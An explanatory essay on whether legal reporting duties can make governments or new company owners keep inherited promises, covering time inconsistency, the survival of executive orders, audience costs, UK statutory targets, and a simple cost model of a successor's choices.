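# Can reporting laws bind the next government, or the next management, to a promise?

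## The problem of binding a successor, and what a reporting duty is

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information at specified times to a legislature, a government agency or the public. Legislatures mostly use these duties to oversee the executive branch, which carries out the laws, though many laws require companies to report too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found more than 3,000 reporting duties in the laws of the 2017–2018 US Congress, and warned that its keyword search had probably missed some.

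Most of these duties exist to inform legislators, but they might also protect promises. A minister sets an environmental target for a date when somebody else will hold the office. A company's founders promise to hold a product back until it is safe, and later sell the company. Each promise is only worth something if a successor keeps it. "Successor" here means whoever later has the power to keep or drop the promise: a new government, a new legislature, or a company's new management or owner. A law that forces the successor to report on the promise might make it harder to drop, or might only produce a document recording that it was dropped.

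### The flood plain

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it later would leave the promiser, or the successor, worse off than keeping it. Much of the modern thinking about such promises goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977).

Suppose everyone would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. Each decision was reasonable when it was made, but the result is worse than the one everybody wanted. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the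 best plan at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In this case, a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem.

The algebra shows where the trouble sits. Let $S$ measure how well society does, let $\pi_2$ be the government's policy in the second of two periods, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what the public does in each period, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ describing how those choices respond to policy. A government that chooses afresh in period two takes $x_1$ as given and picks the policy at which

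$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan has one more term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The factor $\partial X_1/\partial \pi_2$ is the effect of the expected levee on the decision to build a house. By period two the houses are already built, so the government has no reason to consider this effect. Kydland and Prescott argue that this problem arises even when the policymaker is far-sighted, because nothing makes future policymakers weigh what people expected of them earlier.

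### A successor who never promised anything

That model assumes one agreed and unchanging $S$, so the government tempted to build the levee wants the same things as the government that promised not to. The paper mentions a change of administration only briefly, as an event that shifts public expectations at once because the new officials will have different aims.

The problem is harder when a promise has to bind a successor. A government facing only its own temptation has a reason to want to be bound, since it ends up better off by its own standards. A successor with a different $S$ has no such reason, and may have won the election by promising to remove the constraint. Reputation is also a weaker constraint on a successor. Leaders who break their own word are trusted less the next time they give it, whereas a successor can disown the promise as someone else's and may even be applauded for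 it. The successor's reasons to keep the promise therefore have to come from their own interests, such as votes, money, support in the legislature or the risk of losing in court. Because people can see a change of power coming, they may discount the promise years before anyone breaks it.

The two problems overlap in practice. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) study American executive orders (written directives from a president to the executive branch). They note that presidents of the same party as the signer did most of the revoking, and that the signer did about 29% of it. Much of that is probably tidying up, but presidents do go back on their own orders.

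### What it takes to undo a promise

A president can make a promise in several forms, and they differ in who has to act to reverse them.

| Form of promise | What reversal takes in the United States |
|---|---|
| Speech | The president says something else, or stops mentioning it |
| Voluntary accord with companies | Either side stops complying |
| Executive order | The president signs a new order |
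| Nonbinding international agreement | The president announces that the country is leaving, and bears the diplomatic cost |
| Treaty | The president gives notice under the treaty's terms; presidents have done so without a new Senate vote, and the law on this is unsettled |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass a repeal and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto |

The table's order is less exact in the middle than at the ends. An executive order has the force of law (Pew Research Center, 2025) and a nonbinding agreement doesn't, yet any later president can revoke the order alone and at any time. The agreement is lower in the table because foreign governments notice when a president abandons it. Lowande and Poznansky review scholarship consistent with this order, which finds that states can abandon informal agreements more easily than formal ones, and that treaties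 seem to outlast agreements that Congress approves by ordinary vote.

Involving foreign partners doesn't do much to guarantee that a promise will last, though. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump withdrew from it during his first term. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, in a document headed simply "Statement" (Woolley and Peters, 2021, *Biden in Action*). Trump then left a second time. Presidents can reverse purely domestic directives just as regularly. They have imposed, lifted or widened the ban on aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions at each change of party from Reagan to Biden.

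### How long executive orders last

Executive orders survive surprisingly often. The political scientist Sharece Thrower opened up the question in *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which applied survival analysis, a method for estimating how long things last and what ends them, to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Her results supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its own features and the later political climate. Lowande and Poznansky corrected her data and extended it to January 2021, which gave them nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial ones. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party.

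Other counts vary with the method. A later manuscript by Thrower, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and altered half of them in some way. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), found that successors had reversed only 508 of 4,244 orders since Truman, or 12%, at much the same yearly rate whether or not the White House had changed parties. They credit no president with more than 64 reversals, so they must have left out the largest batch, the more than 360 orders that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986. That batch makes up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Reagan's White House called the orders obsolete or inactive.

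That batch is a good reason not to treat an order's survival on paper as a kept promise. Thousands of orders survive because they are routine or finished and nobody has bothered to remove them. The statistical results are also fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's models on the corrected data, adding or dropping control variables could change an effect from positive to negative. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one held up best.

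Orders that a successor dislikes have recently fared much worse than the average order. Woolley and Peters counted the earlier orders that new presidents revoked in roughly their first hundred days: 5 for George W. Bush, 9 for Obama, 13 for Trump in 2017 and 67 for Biden. By mid-April 2025 Trump had revoked 111, all but five of them from Biden's years, according to the American Presidency Project's *Donald Trump-II* (2025), though this count includes memoranda and proclamations and so isn't strictly comparable. He revoked Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence on the first day of his second term. After a year he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders (64%), according to The Washington Times (2026), but Biden's infrastructure and semiconductor statutes were still in force.

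Some orders are hard to reverse because their effects are physically hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders that released, moved or reassigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of the other orders they studied. A president cannot put extracted oil back in the ground or make published information secret again. A promise to keep doing something, such as testing a product before each release, lacks this protection because somebody has to carry it out again every time.

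*Between Two Fires* also finds that presidents altered fewer earlier orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or high public disapproval. This fits the idea that political consequences restrain a successor, but it is only a correlation, and the disapproval was of the president in general, not of any particular broken promise.

### Why put it in a statute, if the next legislature can repeal it?

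Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament can pass an ordinary law that its successors may not repeal. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle for American legislatures in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but added that although a later legislature can change the law for the future, it cannot undo what people have already done under the old one. People have long argued over whether some laws or policies should be entrenched, meaning made harder to change than ordinary ones.

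Repeal is possible, but it takes work. In the United States it usually needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, and most bills also need sixty votes in the Senate to end debate. Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of existing policies that no coalition is big enough to change. A statute inside that range survives even when the president and many legislators want to repeal it. Repeal is much easier for a British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons, but it still has to introduce a bill and defend it in public.

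A reporting duty can give some of this staying power to a promise that lacks it. A new president can drop a voluntary accord without signing anything. But if a statute requires a yearly report on the accord, that requirement stands until Congress repeals it or it reaches its sunset, the date it expires unless Congress renews it. The new president can abandon the policy but still has to account for doing so. The duty falls on whoever holds the office when the report is due, often someone who had no part in the promise.

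### Five kinds of duty

A typical American reporting clause specifies which official must report, what the report must contain, who receives it, when it is due, and whether the duty recurs. These clauses differ a good deal in what they require of a reluctant successor.

The simplest reporting duty is the **periodic report**. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and required it to send recurring reports to Congress and the president. A successor can satisfy this kind of duty by reporting accurately and on time that a policy has stopped.

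A **notification** is due when an official makes a decision, rather than on a fixed schedule. Under the same act, the Secretary of the Navy may waive a limit on ships based overseas if the congressional defence committees get written notice of the waiver, the date the deployment should end and the factors behind the decision. The Congressional Research Service suggests that having to give notice may discourage officials from taking steps that would provoke Congress into legislating.

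A **certification** requires an official to declare at set intervals whether a condition is met. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 called for one every 90 days on whether Iran was carrying out the nuclear deal. The official must either certify or decline to, and can't submit a vague narrative instead.

A **report-and-wait rule** delays the action itself. For major arms sales to most countries, the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress and then, barring a declared emergency, wait thirty days, during which Congress can pass a resolution blocking the sale. Some clauses require a report before the action but no fixed waiting period. For example, the appropriations act for 2017 required the Secretary of State to send Congress a spending plan before committing certain funds for Central America.

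The **explain-if-missed duty** applies to targets, and section 6 of the UK's *Environment Act 2021* is a clear example. Every target set under the act must have a reporting date. By that date the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, must lay before Parliament and publish a statement saying whether the government has met the target, has missed it, or cannot yet tell. After a miss, the minister has twelve months to lay a further report explaining why and setting out the steps taken or planned to reach the standard "as soon as reasonably practicable". Section 6 attaches no fine to a miss. It also has a weakness in that a minister who cannot yet tell must give reasons and report again within six months, but may repeat the same answer any number of times.

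### Two chains

When a government department reports to a legislature, the information changes hands only once, and the legislature has some power over the department because it controls budgets and can summon officials. Even this simple arrangement sometimes fails. The Congressional Research Service points out that nobody keeps a complete inventory of the reports Congress has required or received, so it is hard to establish whether a given report arrived on time. It also notes that some reports contain less than the law requires.

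Reports on a company's promises usually go through an extra step, because the company reports to an agency, which then reports to the legislature. The company can file late or say little. The agency can fail to check what it receives or to pass it on properly, for instance by summarizing twenty filings so generally that no legislator could tell which company had dropped which promise. New owners may also take over the company while a new government appoints new people to run the agency. If the two get on well, the agency can stop asking hard questions without any change in the law. Some laws require the company to publish its report directly, so that journalists, investors and competitors can read it whatever the agency does.

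## The case for: how a required report can make reversal costly

Suppose a government promises to inspect every road bridge once a year, and then loses an election. The new government would rather spend the money elsewhere. If no law requires a report, it can let the inspections lapse without announcing it. The public may find out only years later, when a bridge closes and a different minister holds the job.

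Now suppose a statute requires the transport minister to tell the legislature, by 31 March each year, how many bridges the department inspected. Supporters of reporting duties argue that this makes it more politically damaging to let inspections lapse. The lapse becomes public on a date that the minister didn't choose and can't postpone until after an election. The minister has to sign the statement, so it is harder to blame a predecessor or a junior official. The statement also reaches people who can act on it, such as opposition legislators, road hauliers, local newspapers and lawyers for anyone who gets hurt. A minister who expects these consequences may decide to keep inspecting. The benefit is then hard to observe, because the report shows only that inspections continued.

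Political scientists have studied most of the links in this argument, though usually with some other problem in mind than a change of government.

### Somebody has to complain

Few legislators would read the bridge report, but McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, offered a reason why that may not matter. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for misconduct in government agencies, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for the people affected to complain. In a later article, *Abdication or Delegation*, McCubbins explains that politicians prefer to wait because it takes less of their time, a complaint shows that some constituent cares, and they can claim credit for fixing the problem. A patrol might find problems that would win them no votes to fix. He adds that legislators need only enough information to judge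 whether an agency is serving their interests, not a mastery of the technical detail.

A yearly report may be more useful for raising alarms than for patrols. Hauliers who suspect that inspections have stopped can quote the minister's own figure, instead of having to prove their case against a department that holds all the records. Interest groups also help sympathetic legislators to act once the alarm has gone off, as Hall and Miler (2008) point out. The people who raise alarms have interests of their own, so legislators have some reason to doubt them, as Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. An official figure gives legislators something to check a complaint against.

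Agencies appear to respond to this kind of pressure. Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects agencies' behaviour, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. But fire-alarm theory concerns an agency that strays from what Congress wanted. After a change of government, the legislative majority may also want the inspections to stop. McCubbins concedes a version of this difficulty. An agency that pleases either chamber or the president is usually safe, because overturning its decision takes new legislation.

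A warning that a successor has broken the promise will therefore often reach people who lack the votes to legislate. They can still hold a press conference, support a lawsuit or campaign on the issue at the next election, and the case for reporting depends mostly on this kind of pressure.

The effect of a required report also depends on somebody being there to complain. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often lack the outside scrutiny that federal agencies get. They are less transparent on the whole, fewer watchdog groups follow them, and the state press is shrinking. A required report adds the most information where nobody else is producing any, but it has little effect if nobody reads it.

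### Procedures that outlast the people who wrote them

In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast asked how the winners of a legislative fight can protect what they won. The winners can't dictate every later decision, but they can write the procedure that settles who takes part, at what stage and on what evidence. McCubbins calls this stacking the deck. A well-stacked procedure gives the groups that supported a law a lasting place in carrying it out, and because procedures rarely change, those groups can keep their influence long after the original coalition has broken up. Legislators can even bind themselves this way, so that policy doesn't automatically change when the majority shifts.

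One of McCubbins's examples, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, created a kind of reporting duty. It made federal agencies file statements on the environmental impact of projects they proposed. Environmental groups had recently become much better organised, and the act brought them into decisions earlier and made it easier for them to sue. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a court required the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, to follow the act. Approving a plant now required an impact report. McCubbins says the changed procedures effectively halted construction, with companies ordering no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 1985 and cancelling every project planned after 1974.

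Rising building costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed, so the act deserves only part of the credit. Still, a law that mainly required agencies to write something down let environmental groups influence decisions even without allies in office, because they could sue over a missing or inadequate statement. Most reporting duties have much weaker enforcement.

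Procedures also determine who has to prove what. An American drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. When McCubbins wrote, the agency had not managed to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority, except those that posed an imminent risk. A reporting duty shifts the burden in a smaller way, by requiring the minister to account for the bridge inspections instead of leaving critics to establish that they stopped.

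The evidence on deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays to doctors. The agency in charge had to publish its proposals and invite comments. It was more responsive to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. A procedure open to everybody can end up serving those with the most to lose. Later majorities can also change the procedures, as McCubbins's own examples show. In 1981 Congress changed the rules of the Consumer Product Safety Commission to give trade associations a chance to write voluntary standards, which prevented consumer testing groups from controlling the commission's agenda.

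### What an audience can charge

None of this matters to a successor who loses nothing when the breach comes out. What leaders lose at home by backing down in public is usually called "audience costs". Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does a leader more damage the longer the public confrontation has gone on. The leader with the stronger domestic audience has more to lose, so is less likely to retreat. Because the other side knows this, the threat of punishment at home makes the leader more believable abroad.

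Parts of the theory apply to road bridges as well as military crises. Levy and colleagues argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should punish a leader who breaks a promise to hold back as well as one who makes an empty threat. A promise to hold back resembles, for example, a company's promise not to release an unsafe product. The public also has to hear about the breach. Potter and Baum argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (2010) that leaders can commit themselves in this way only where the press is independent and effective. A required report helps inform the public by giving journalists a document and a date.

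In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) fitted a model to international disputes between 1993 and 2007 and found that audience costs constrained leaders in 78% of pairs of countries (counting each pair once in each direction). They inferred these costs from the disputes rather than measuring voters' anger directly.

Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept*, analysed governing parties across 69 elections in 14 countries. They estimate that a party that kept all its campaign promises could expect to roughly hold its vote share. One that broke about 40% of them could expect to lose around five percentage points, and one that broke them all could expect to lose around fifteen. The estimates account for inflation and unemployment, but parties that break many promises may also lose votes because they govern badly in other ways.

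Those parties were punished for breaking their own promises, and Fearon's leaders took their public stands themselves, whereas a successor inherits a promise someone else made. Supporters of reporting duties could answer that the report can turn an inherited promise into the successor's own. A new minister who isn't ready to announce a reversal in the first year will sign a statement that the inspections are continuing. Dropping them in the second year would then contradict that signed statement. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody in this literature seems to have tested it. Reporting also won't restrain a successor who campaigned against the promise and drops it on the first day.

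Voters sometimes punish a leader of their own party for going back on a commitment. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect*, ran an experiment during the presidential transition of 2016 and found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making a threat and backing down. In a randomised survey experiment on trade agreements, however, Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or policies*, found that only people without a view on free trade minded when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. Those who already had a view, for or against, reacted little. Exposing a reversal should therefore do the most political damage on subjects where voters haven't taken sides, which probably include bridge inspection and don't include aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions.

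### Why repeal is harder than it looks

A successor who dislikes the report could try to get rid of it, but British experience with legislated targets suggests why many would hesitate. These are goals that Parliament writes into law, usually with a date, such as ending fuel poverty by 2016. Jill Rutter and William Knighton examined these laws in a 2012 paper for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, and their colleague Emma Norris summarised the arguments the same year.

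Norris explains that these laws are designed to be harder to reverse than ordinary laws. Some add requirements for consultation or voting, and others create a commitment that few governments would want to be seen abandoning. A government can quietly let progress on child poverty stall, but if it tries to repeal the target, the opposition can shape the news coverage. A reader who commented on Norris's article argued that repealing a target looks like a failure to live up to the ambition of a more progressive era, whereas a government can replace ordinary rules about rights and duties with different ones. The same reader noticed that governments have a reason to put off repeal until the target is plainly out of reach, and to leave the embarrassment to someone else. Until the law is repealed, the government must keep reporting.

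Targets can also change what happens inside government. Norris gives the example of the Climate Change Act, Britain's law on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which helped the environment and energy departments win other departments' cooperation and focused ministers' attention. It also gave some certainty to businesses considering long-term green investments, and this effect could be the most durable. On Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, people built houses because they expected the government to break its word, and then needed it to do so. By contrast, a company that invests because it expects the government to keep its word has good reason to complain loudly if a successor doesn't.

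Norris thinks that independent bodies that monitor progress, such as the Committee on Climate Change, often do more than the targets themselves. This suggests that the effect of a reporting duty depends partly on who else comments on the report. If a minister's report understates a failure, an independent committee can describe it plainly the same week.

### The successor's sums

A small model combines these arguments. Let $B$ be what the successor gains by reversing the promise, such as money saved or the approval of a lobby that wanted the reversal. Let $A$ be what the successor loses in votes, support, money or legal standing once people know about the breach. The successor can reverse the promise in three ways.

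They can break the promise and honestly report the breach. People who matter then notice it with probability $p_1$, so the expected cost is $p_1A$.

The next government or management can break the promise and withhold the report. It then faces a penalty $W$, which might be an angry committee hearing, a frozen budget or a court order. People may still discover the breach, with probability $p_2$, and the missing report is a clue.

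The next government or management can instead repeal the duty and then break the promise. Repeal loses votes, takes legislative time and brings bad publicity, a total burden of $R$. People then discover the breach with probability $p_0$, the same as if the duty had never existed.

The successor will pick the cheapest of these, so the promise holds only if $B$ is smaller than all three costs:

$$B<\min\{\,p_1A,\;\; W+p_2A,\;\; R+p_0A\,\}.$$

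This example uses illustrative numbers: $B=10$, $A=15$, $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.5$, $p_0=0.4$, $W=3$ and $R=5$. With no reporting duty, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $0.4\times15=6$ and a gain of 10, so the successor breaks it. The table shows what happens with a duty in place, and then when one number changes and the rest stay the same.

| Case | Break and report | Break and withhold | Repeal, then break | What the successor does |
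|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 13.5 | 10.5 | 11 | Keeps the promise |
| Weak penalty for a missing report ($W=1$) | 13.5 | 8.5 | 11 | Withholds the report |
| Easy repeal ($R=2$) | 13.5 | 10.5 | 8 | Repeals the duty |
| Indifferent audience ($A=6$) | 5.4 | 6 | 7.4 | Breaks the promise openly |

The promise barely survives in the first row. One weak point in the law is enough to lose it, however strong the rest is.

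It also helps to ask how much the duty adds. Without it the successor already faces a cost of $p_0A$. Subtracting that from each of the three costs gives the duty's own contribution:

$$\min\{\,(p_1-p_0)A,\;\; W+(p_2-p_0)A,\;\; R\,\}.$$

With the starting numbers, this is the smallest of 7.5, 4.5 and 5, so the duty raises the cost of breaking the promise by 4.5, from 6 to 10.5. It therefore makes a difference only when a successor would gain between 6 and 10.5 by breaking the promise. If the gain is smaller, the successor would keep the promise even without the duty, and if it is larger, the successor breaks the promise despite the duty.

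The duty can never add more than $R$, so it does nothing for a legislature that could repeal it without loss. The same clause should therefore be worth more in Washington than in London, where repeal is usually easier. Strengthening the law helps only if it makes the easiest way out harder. In the example, the easiest way out is to withhold the report, so publicity that made honest reports certain to be noticed, raising $p_1$ to 1, would change nothing. Raising $W$ would help, but once $W$ passes 3.5, repeal becomes the easiest way out and a heavier penalty has no further effect.

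This argument assumes that exposure hurts the successor. Sometimes the successor's supporters want the promise broken, and then $A$ is negative. Suppose $A=-5$. With no duty to report, the successor can expect to gain 2, on top of $B$, from the chance that people notice the reversal. A prominent official report raises that gain to 4.5. The duty then makes breaking the promise more attractive, and the successor has every reason to file on time and publicize the report.

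### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the successor knows all the numbers, but real successors have to guess how angry people will be and whether a newspaper will pick up the story. A cautious one might keep a promise even when the expected loss from breaking it is a little below the gain, to avoid the worst outcome. The people who write the law are even less certain, because they don't know who the successor will be. Suppose they think $B$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. With the starting numbers, the duty would raise the chance that the promise survives from 30% to 52.5%. That is a real improvement for anyone deciding whether to rely on the promise, though it would still fail nearly half the time.

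Officials' habits are missing as well. Once a department has to count inspected bridges every year, somebody has that job and managers plan their budgets around the figure. Stopping then takes a decision and some awkward conversations, which lowers $B$. The size of this effect depends on the department. Power to Persuade's *Implementing Targets in UK Government* suggests that a target works best when the centre of government is strongly committed to it and it fits what the organisation sees as its own problems, and that implementation is weak when neither is true. A hostile successor removes that central commitment, so an inherited promise has to depend on officials who find the work useful.

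The model also holds everyone's opinions fixed, but people sometimes learn from what they read. A new minister who planned to cut the inspections might read in the first report that they found forty cracked beams last year, and change their mind. The successor can also use the report to persuade others. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes a survey experiment on leaders who back down in foreign crises. Most of the lost approval came from the impression that the leader was incompetent, which accounted for a 28% drop, far more than inconsistency did. The size of the loss depended on what the researchers told respondents about the crisis. So a minister who uses the report to give a convincing reason for the reversal may lose very little approval. That is how things should work when the reason is good, but a minister who writes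 well may lose just as little with a bad one.

Finally, the promise is fixed in the model, but the people making it know about the report too and can adjust what they promise. The economists Lang and Schudy ran an experiment on campaign promises in which participants had real money at stake. When others could see whether they kept their promises, participants broke fewer of them but also made less generous ones. Similarly, a government that must report every year on whether it kept a promise to inspect bridges may promise to inspect only the old ones instead of all of them.

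## The case against: too weak to bind a successor, or wrong to bind one

In her article for the LSE, Norris says that she and her colleagues asked a private roundtable of lawyers and policy advisers whether a legislated target is "a commitment device, a political gesture or a constitutional outrage". Supporters of reporting duties see a commitment device. Some critics see a gesture and others an outrage, and they disagree with each other as much as with the supporters, since a law too weak to affect the next government can hardly violate its freedom.

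### A promise that somebody else pays for

A government that passes a law requiring yearly inspections of every bridge by 2040 gets the publicity now. A later government will have to pay the inspectors and, if the inspections don't happen, explain why to Parliament. The government passing the law therefore has a reason to promise more than it would if it had to pay, and the later the deadline, the stronger that reason is.

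The former House of Commons clerk Eliot Wilson gives the example of Scotland in *It's no surprise the SNP's climate change law has failed*. In 2019 Nicola Sturgeon's government committed itself to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 75% by 2030, a goal she presented as the most demanding in the world. Five years later the government, under a different leader, abandoned it. Scotland had missed eight of its previous twelve annual targets, and public knowledge of the misses had not brought about the missing cuts. The official climate advisers no longer thought the 2030 goal achievable.

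Wilson also thinks politicians who have written a goal into law may feel they have achieved something. He recalls that in 2019, when the House of Commons passed a resolution declaring a climate emergency, an opposition spokeswoman immediately asked how anyone could monitor progress on it. The Speaker could only refer her to Parliament's ordinary scrutiny of the government. But that resolution had no reporting duty attached, so a supporter of reporting duties could fairly treat the episode as an argument for having one.

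Norris (2012), in *Policy gold or wooden spoon*, adds that targets with too few penalties can devalue the legislative process. If a minister can break a law and remedy the breach by writing to Parliament, other ministers learn that some laws are optional. For example, the British government's 2010 draft bill on overseas aid would have obliged ministers to spend 0.7% of national income on aid and explain any shortfall to Parliament, but it also provided that missing the target would not make anything anyone did or failed to do unlawful.

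Such a clause is defensible because, without it, somebody could try to overturn an unrelated road contract on the ground that the money should have gone to aid. But the clause also means that the only consequence of a breach is having to explain it to Parliament.

### What a court can do about a missed target

The legal scholar Colin Reid (2012), in *A New Sort of Duty*, asked whether stronger wording would help. Most duties on British ministers concern their own conduct, such as producing a plan, consulting somebody, taking a factor into account, reporting to Parliament, or making reasonable efforts towards a goal. Reid noticed that a few recent laws instead required ministers to achieve a result, which he called an "outcome" duty. The Climate Change Act 2008 originally obliged the Secretary of State to ensure that Britain's net emissions in 2050 were at least 80% below 1990 levels. The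 duty had no qualification such as "so far as reasonably practicable", even though the result depends on the choices of millions of drivers, farmers and factory owners. The Child Poverty Act 2010 created a similar duty for 2020, which Parliament repealed in 2016.

British judges are reluctant to decide how governments should spend money. In 2009 the campaign group Friends of the Earth went to the Court of Appeal over fuel poverty, which is when households can't afford to heat their homes. The law required the government to have a strategy for tackling fuel poverty and to make reasonable efforts to carry it out. The court held that ministers had not promised to succeed, and that it would be "constitutionally startling" for judges to rearrange public spending.

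An outcome duty removes part of this difficulty. Parliament has already chosen the priority, and official figures show whether the government met the target, so a judge can find a breach without weighing one policy against another. Enforcing the target is harder. A lawsuit before 2050 may be premature because the government might still succeed, and one after 2050 may be pointless because nobody can go back and cut that year's emissions. The judge could declare that the government had missed the target, but the official report would already have shown that. Ordering anything more specific would mean choosing between, say, insulating houses and closing power stations, which is the kind of decision judges were trying to avoid. Reid calls this "something of a paradox".

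Courts outside the government concerned can be stricter. The European Court of Justice found Britain in breach of European law over the quality of its bathing water, and accepted no excuses beyond the exceptions in the directive. Reid concludes that, within Britain, reports to Parliament are the main way of enforcing the climate targets.

He still thinks the legal form matters, for much the same reasons as Norris, but he warns that putting a promise into statute may also make it easier for opponents to attack. As a target becomes more expensive to meet, a government may find it harder to resist a popular campaign in Parliament to amend one conspicuous number than an attack on a tangle of separate policies.

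The Labour government's Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010 shows how briefly such a law can last. It required the Treasury to halve public borrowing, as a share of national income, between 2010 and 2014. Like the draft aid bill, it held ministers to account only through reports to Parliament. Labour lost power in May 2010, and the new coalition repealed the act the following year. Repeal was probably easy because the coalition was itself campaigning loudly for lower borrowing, so nobody could accuse it of abandoning the goal.

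### What has to stand behind a report

Rutter became more sceptical of legal duties in her later work. The Institute for Government's *Government must do more to ensure policy coherence on net zero* presents her study of proposals for a "net zero test", which would check ministers' decisions against the target of cutting net emissions to zero by 2050. Ministers had supported a new coal mine in Cumbria and cut the tax on domestic flights when that target was already law. Existing tests, such as those on equality, had not prevented bad decisions either, and Rutter warned that officials can game them and reduce them to box-ticking. She wanted ministers to publish the emissions cuts they expected from each policy, in a form that somebody outside the government could check, and suggested a new independent body to forecast the effects.

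The sceptics conclude that a report restrains a successor only if an independent reviewer, a court or a waiting period backs it.

A reviewer makes it harder to file a flattering report. The coalition that repealed Labour's borrowing targets set up the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances and reports to Parliament. In 2024 the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, proposed a "fiscal lock" law to ensure that this office scrutinised major tax and spending plans. She wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2022 "mini-budget", tax cuts that an earlier government announced without an official forecast and that alarmed financial markets. Uhlig, in *Reeves' fiscal lock legislation deemed 'largely performative'*, quotes Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, who thought a chancellor "determined to misbehave" could almost certainly get around the law. He expected any real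 effect to be a modest increase in the office's power relative to the Treasury. A hostile successor may also be able to cut a reviewer's budget or appoint a friendlier reviewer.

A court can order an official to produce a missing document even when it can't order the result. In *Janecek v Freistaat Bayern*, a German case that Reid discusses, the European Court of Justice ruled that a resident could require the authorities to draw up an action plan for polluted air, but not one that guaranteed clean air. A court with only this power can stop a successor from withholding a report, but does little about a successor who reports the breach promptly and honestly.

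A waiting period gives opponents notice of a decision before it takes effect and time to sue, protest or try to change the law. But it only works when there is a definite act to delay, such as an arms sale or a product release. When a government lets bridge inspections lapse, there is no particular day when a waiting period could begin.

Even a duty with no such support might have some effect. The Spectator's *The EU's bizarre new climate change targets* is sceptical about legal targets but accepts that they bind future governments "to a small extent", and adds that they help ministers resist pressure from their own backbenchers, for instance to cut aid. That help may matter more than it seems, because many successors are lukewarm about an old promise rather than hostile to it, and a minister who would mildly prefer to keep it can point to the law when colleagues demand the money.

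### Should anyone want the next government bound?

Other critics worry that these laws might work. People vote partly to change policy, and their votes change little if a new government has to continue the old one's programme. Wilson thinks that Parliament cannot bind its successors and that it is "improper" to try, because the pressures behind a law may be temporary. Reid cites a fellow lawyer, Aileen McHarg, who thought the Climate Change Act could reasonably count as a constitutional measure because it restrains short-term politics for the sake of the long term, but who acknowledged the argument that binding future generations in this way is undemocratic.

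The objection is strongest when the government making the promise is about to leave office. In June 2019, after Theresa May had announced her resignation, her government moved to replace the 80% emissions target with net zero. It used secondary legislation, meaning regulations made under an existing act, which Parliament considers much more quickly than a bill. Rutter's *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate* complains that "a prime minister in search of a legacy" was making her government's biggest economic policy decision with minimal discussion. May's change had wide support, and few people would call it a trap for her successor.

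An outgoing government could enact a target that it doubts anyone can afford and require a yearly report on it. If the new ministers find the money, the old government gets its policy. If they don't, they have to admit failure every year, even if the original promise was foolish, and the old government's party can quote the admission at the next election.

### Bicycles in the park

American lawyers have argued for decades over whether to keep the principle, accepted in *Fletcher v. Peck*, that a legislature can't prevent its statutes from being repealed. Ohio once passed a law that "permanently established" Canfield as the seat of its county. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court let a later legislature move the seat, reasoning that every legislature has the same power as the one before it.

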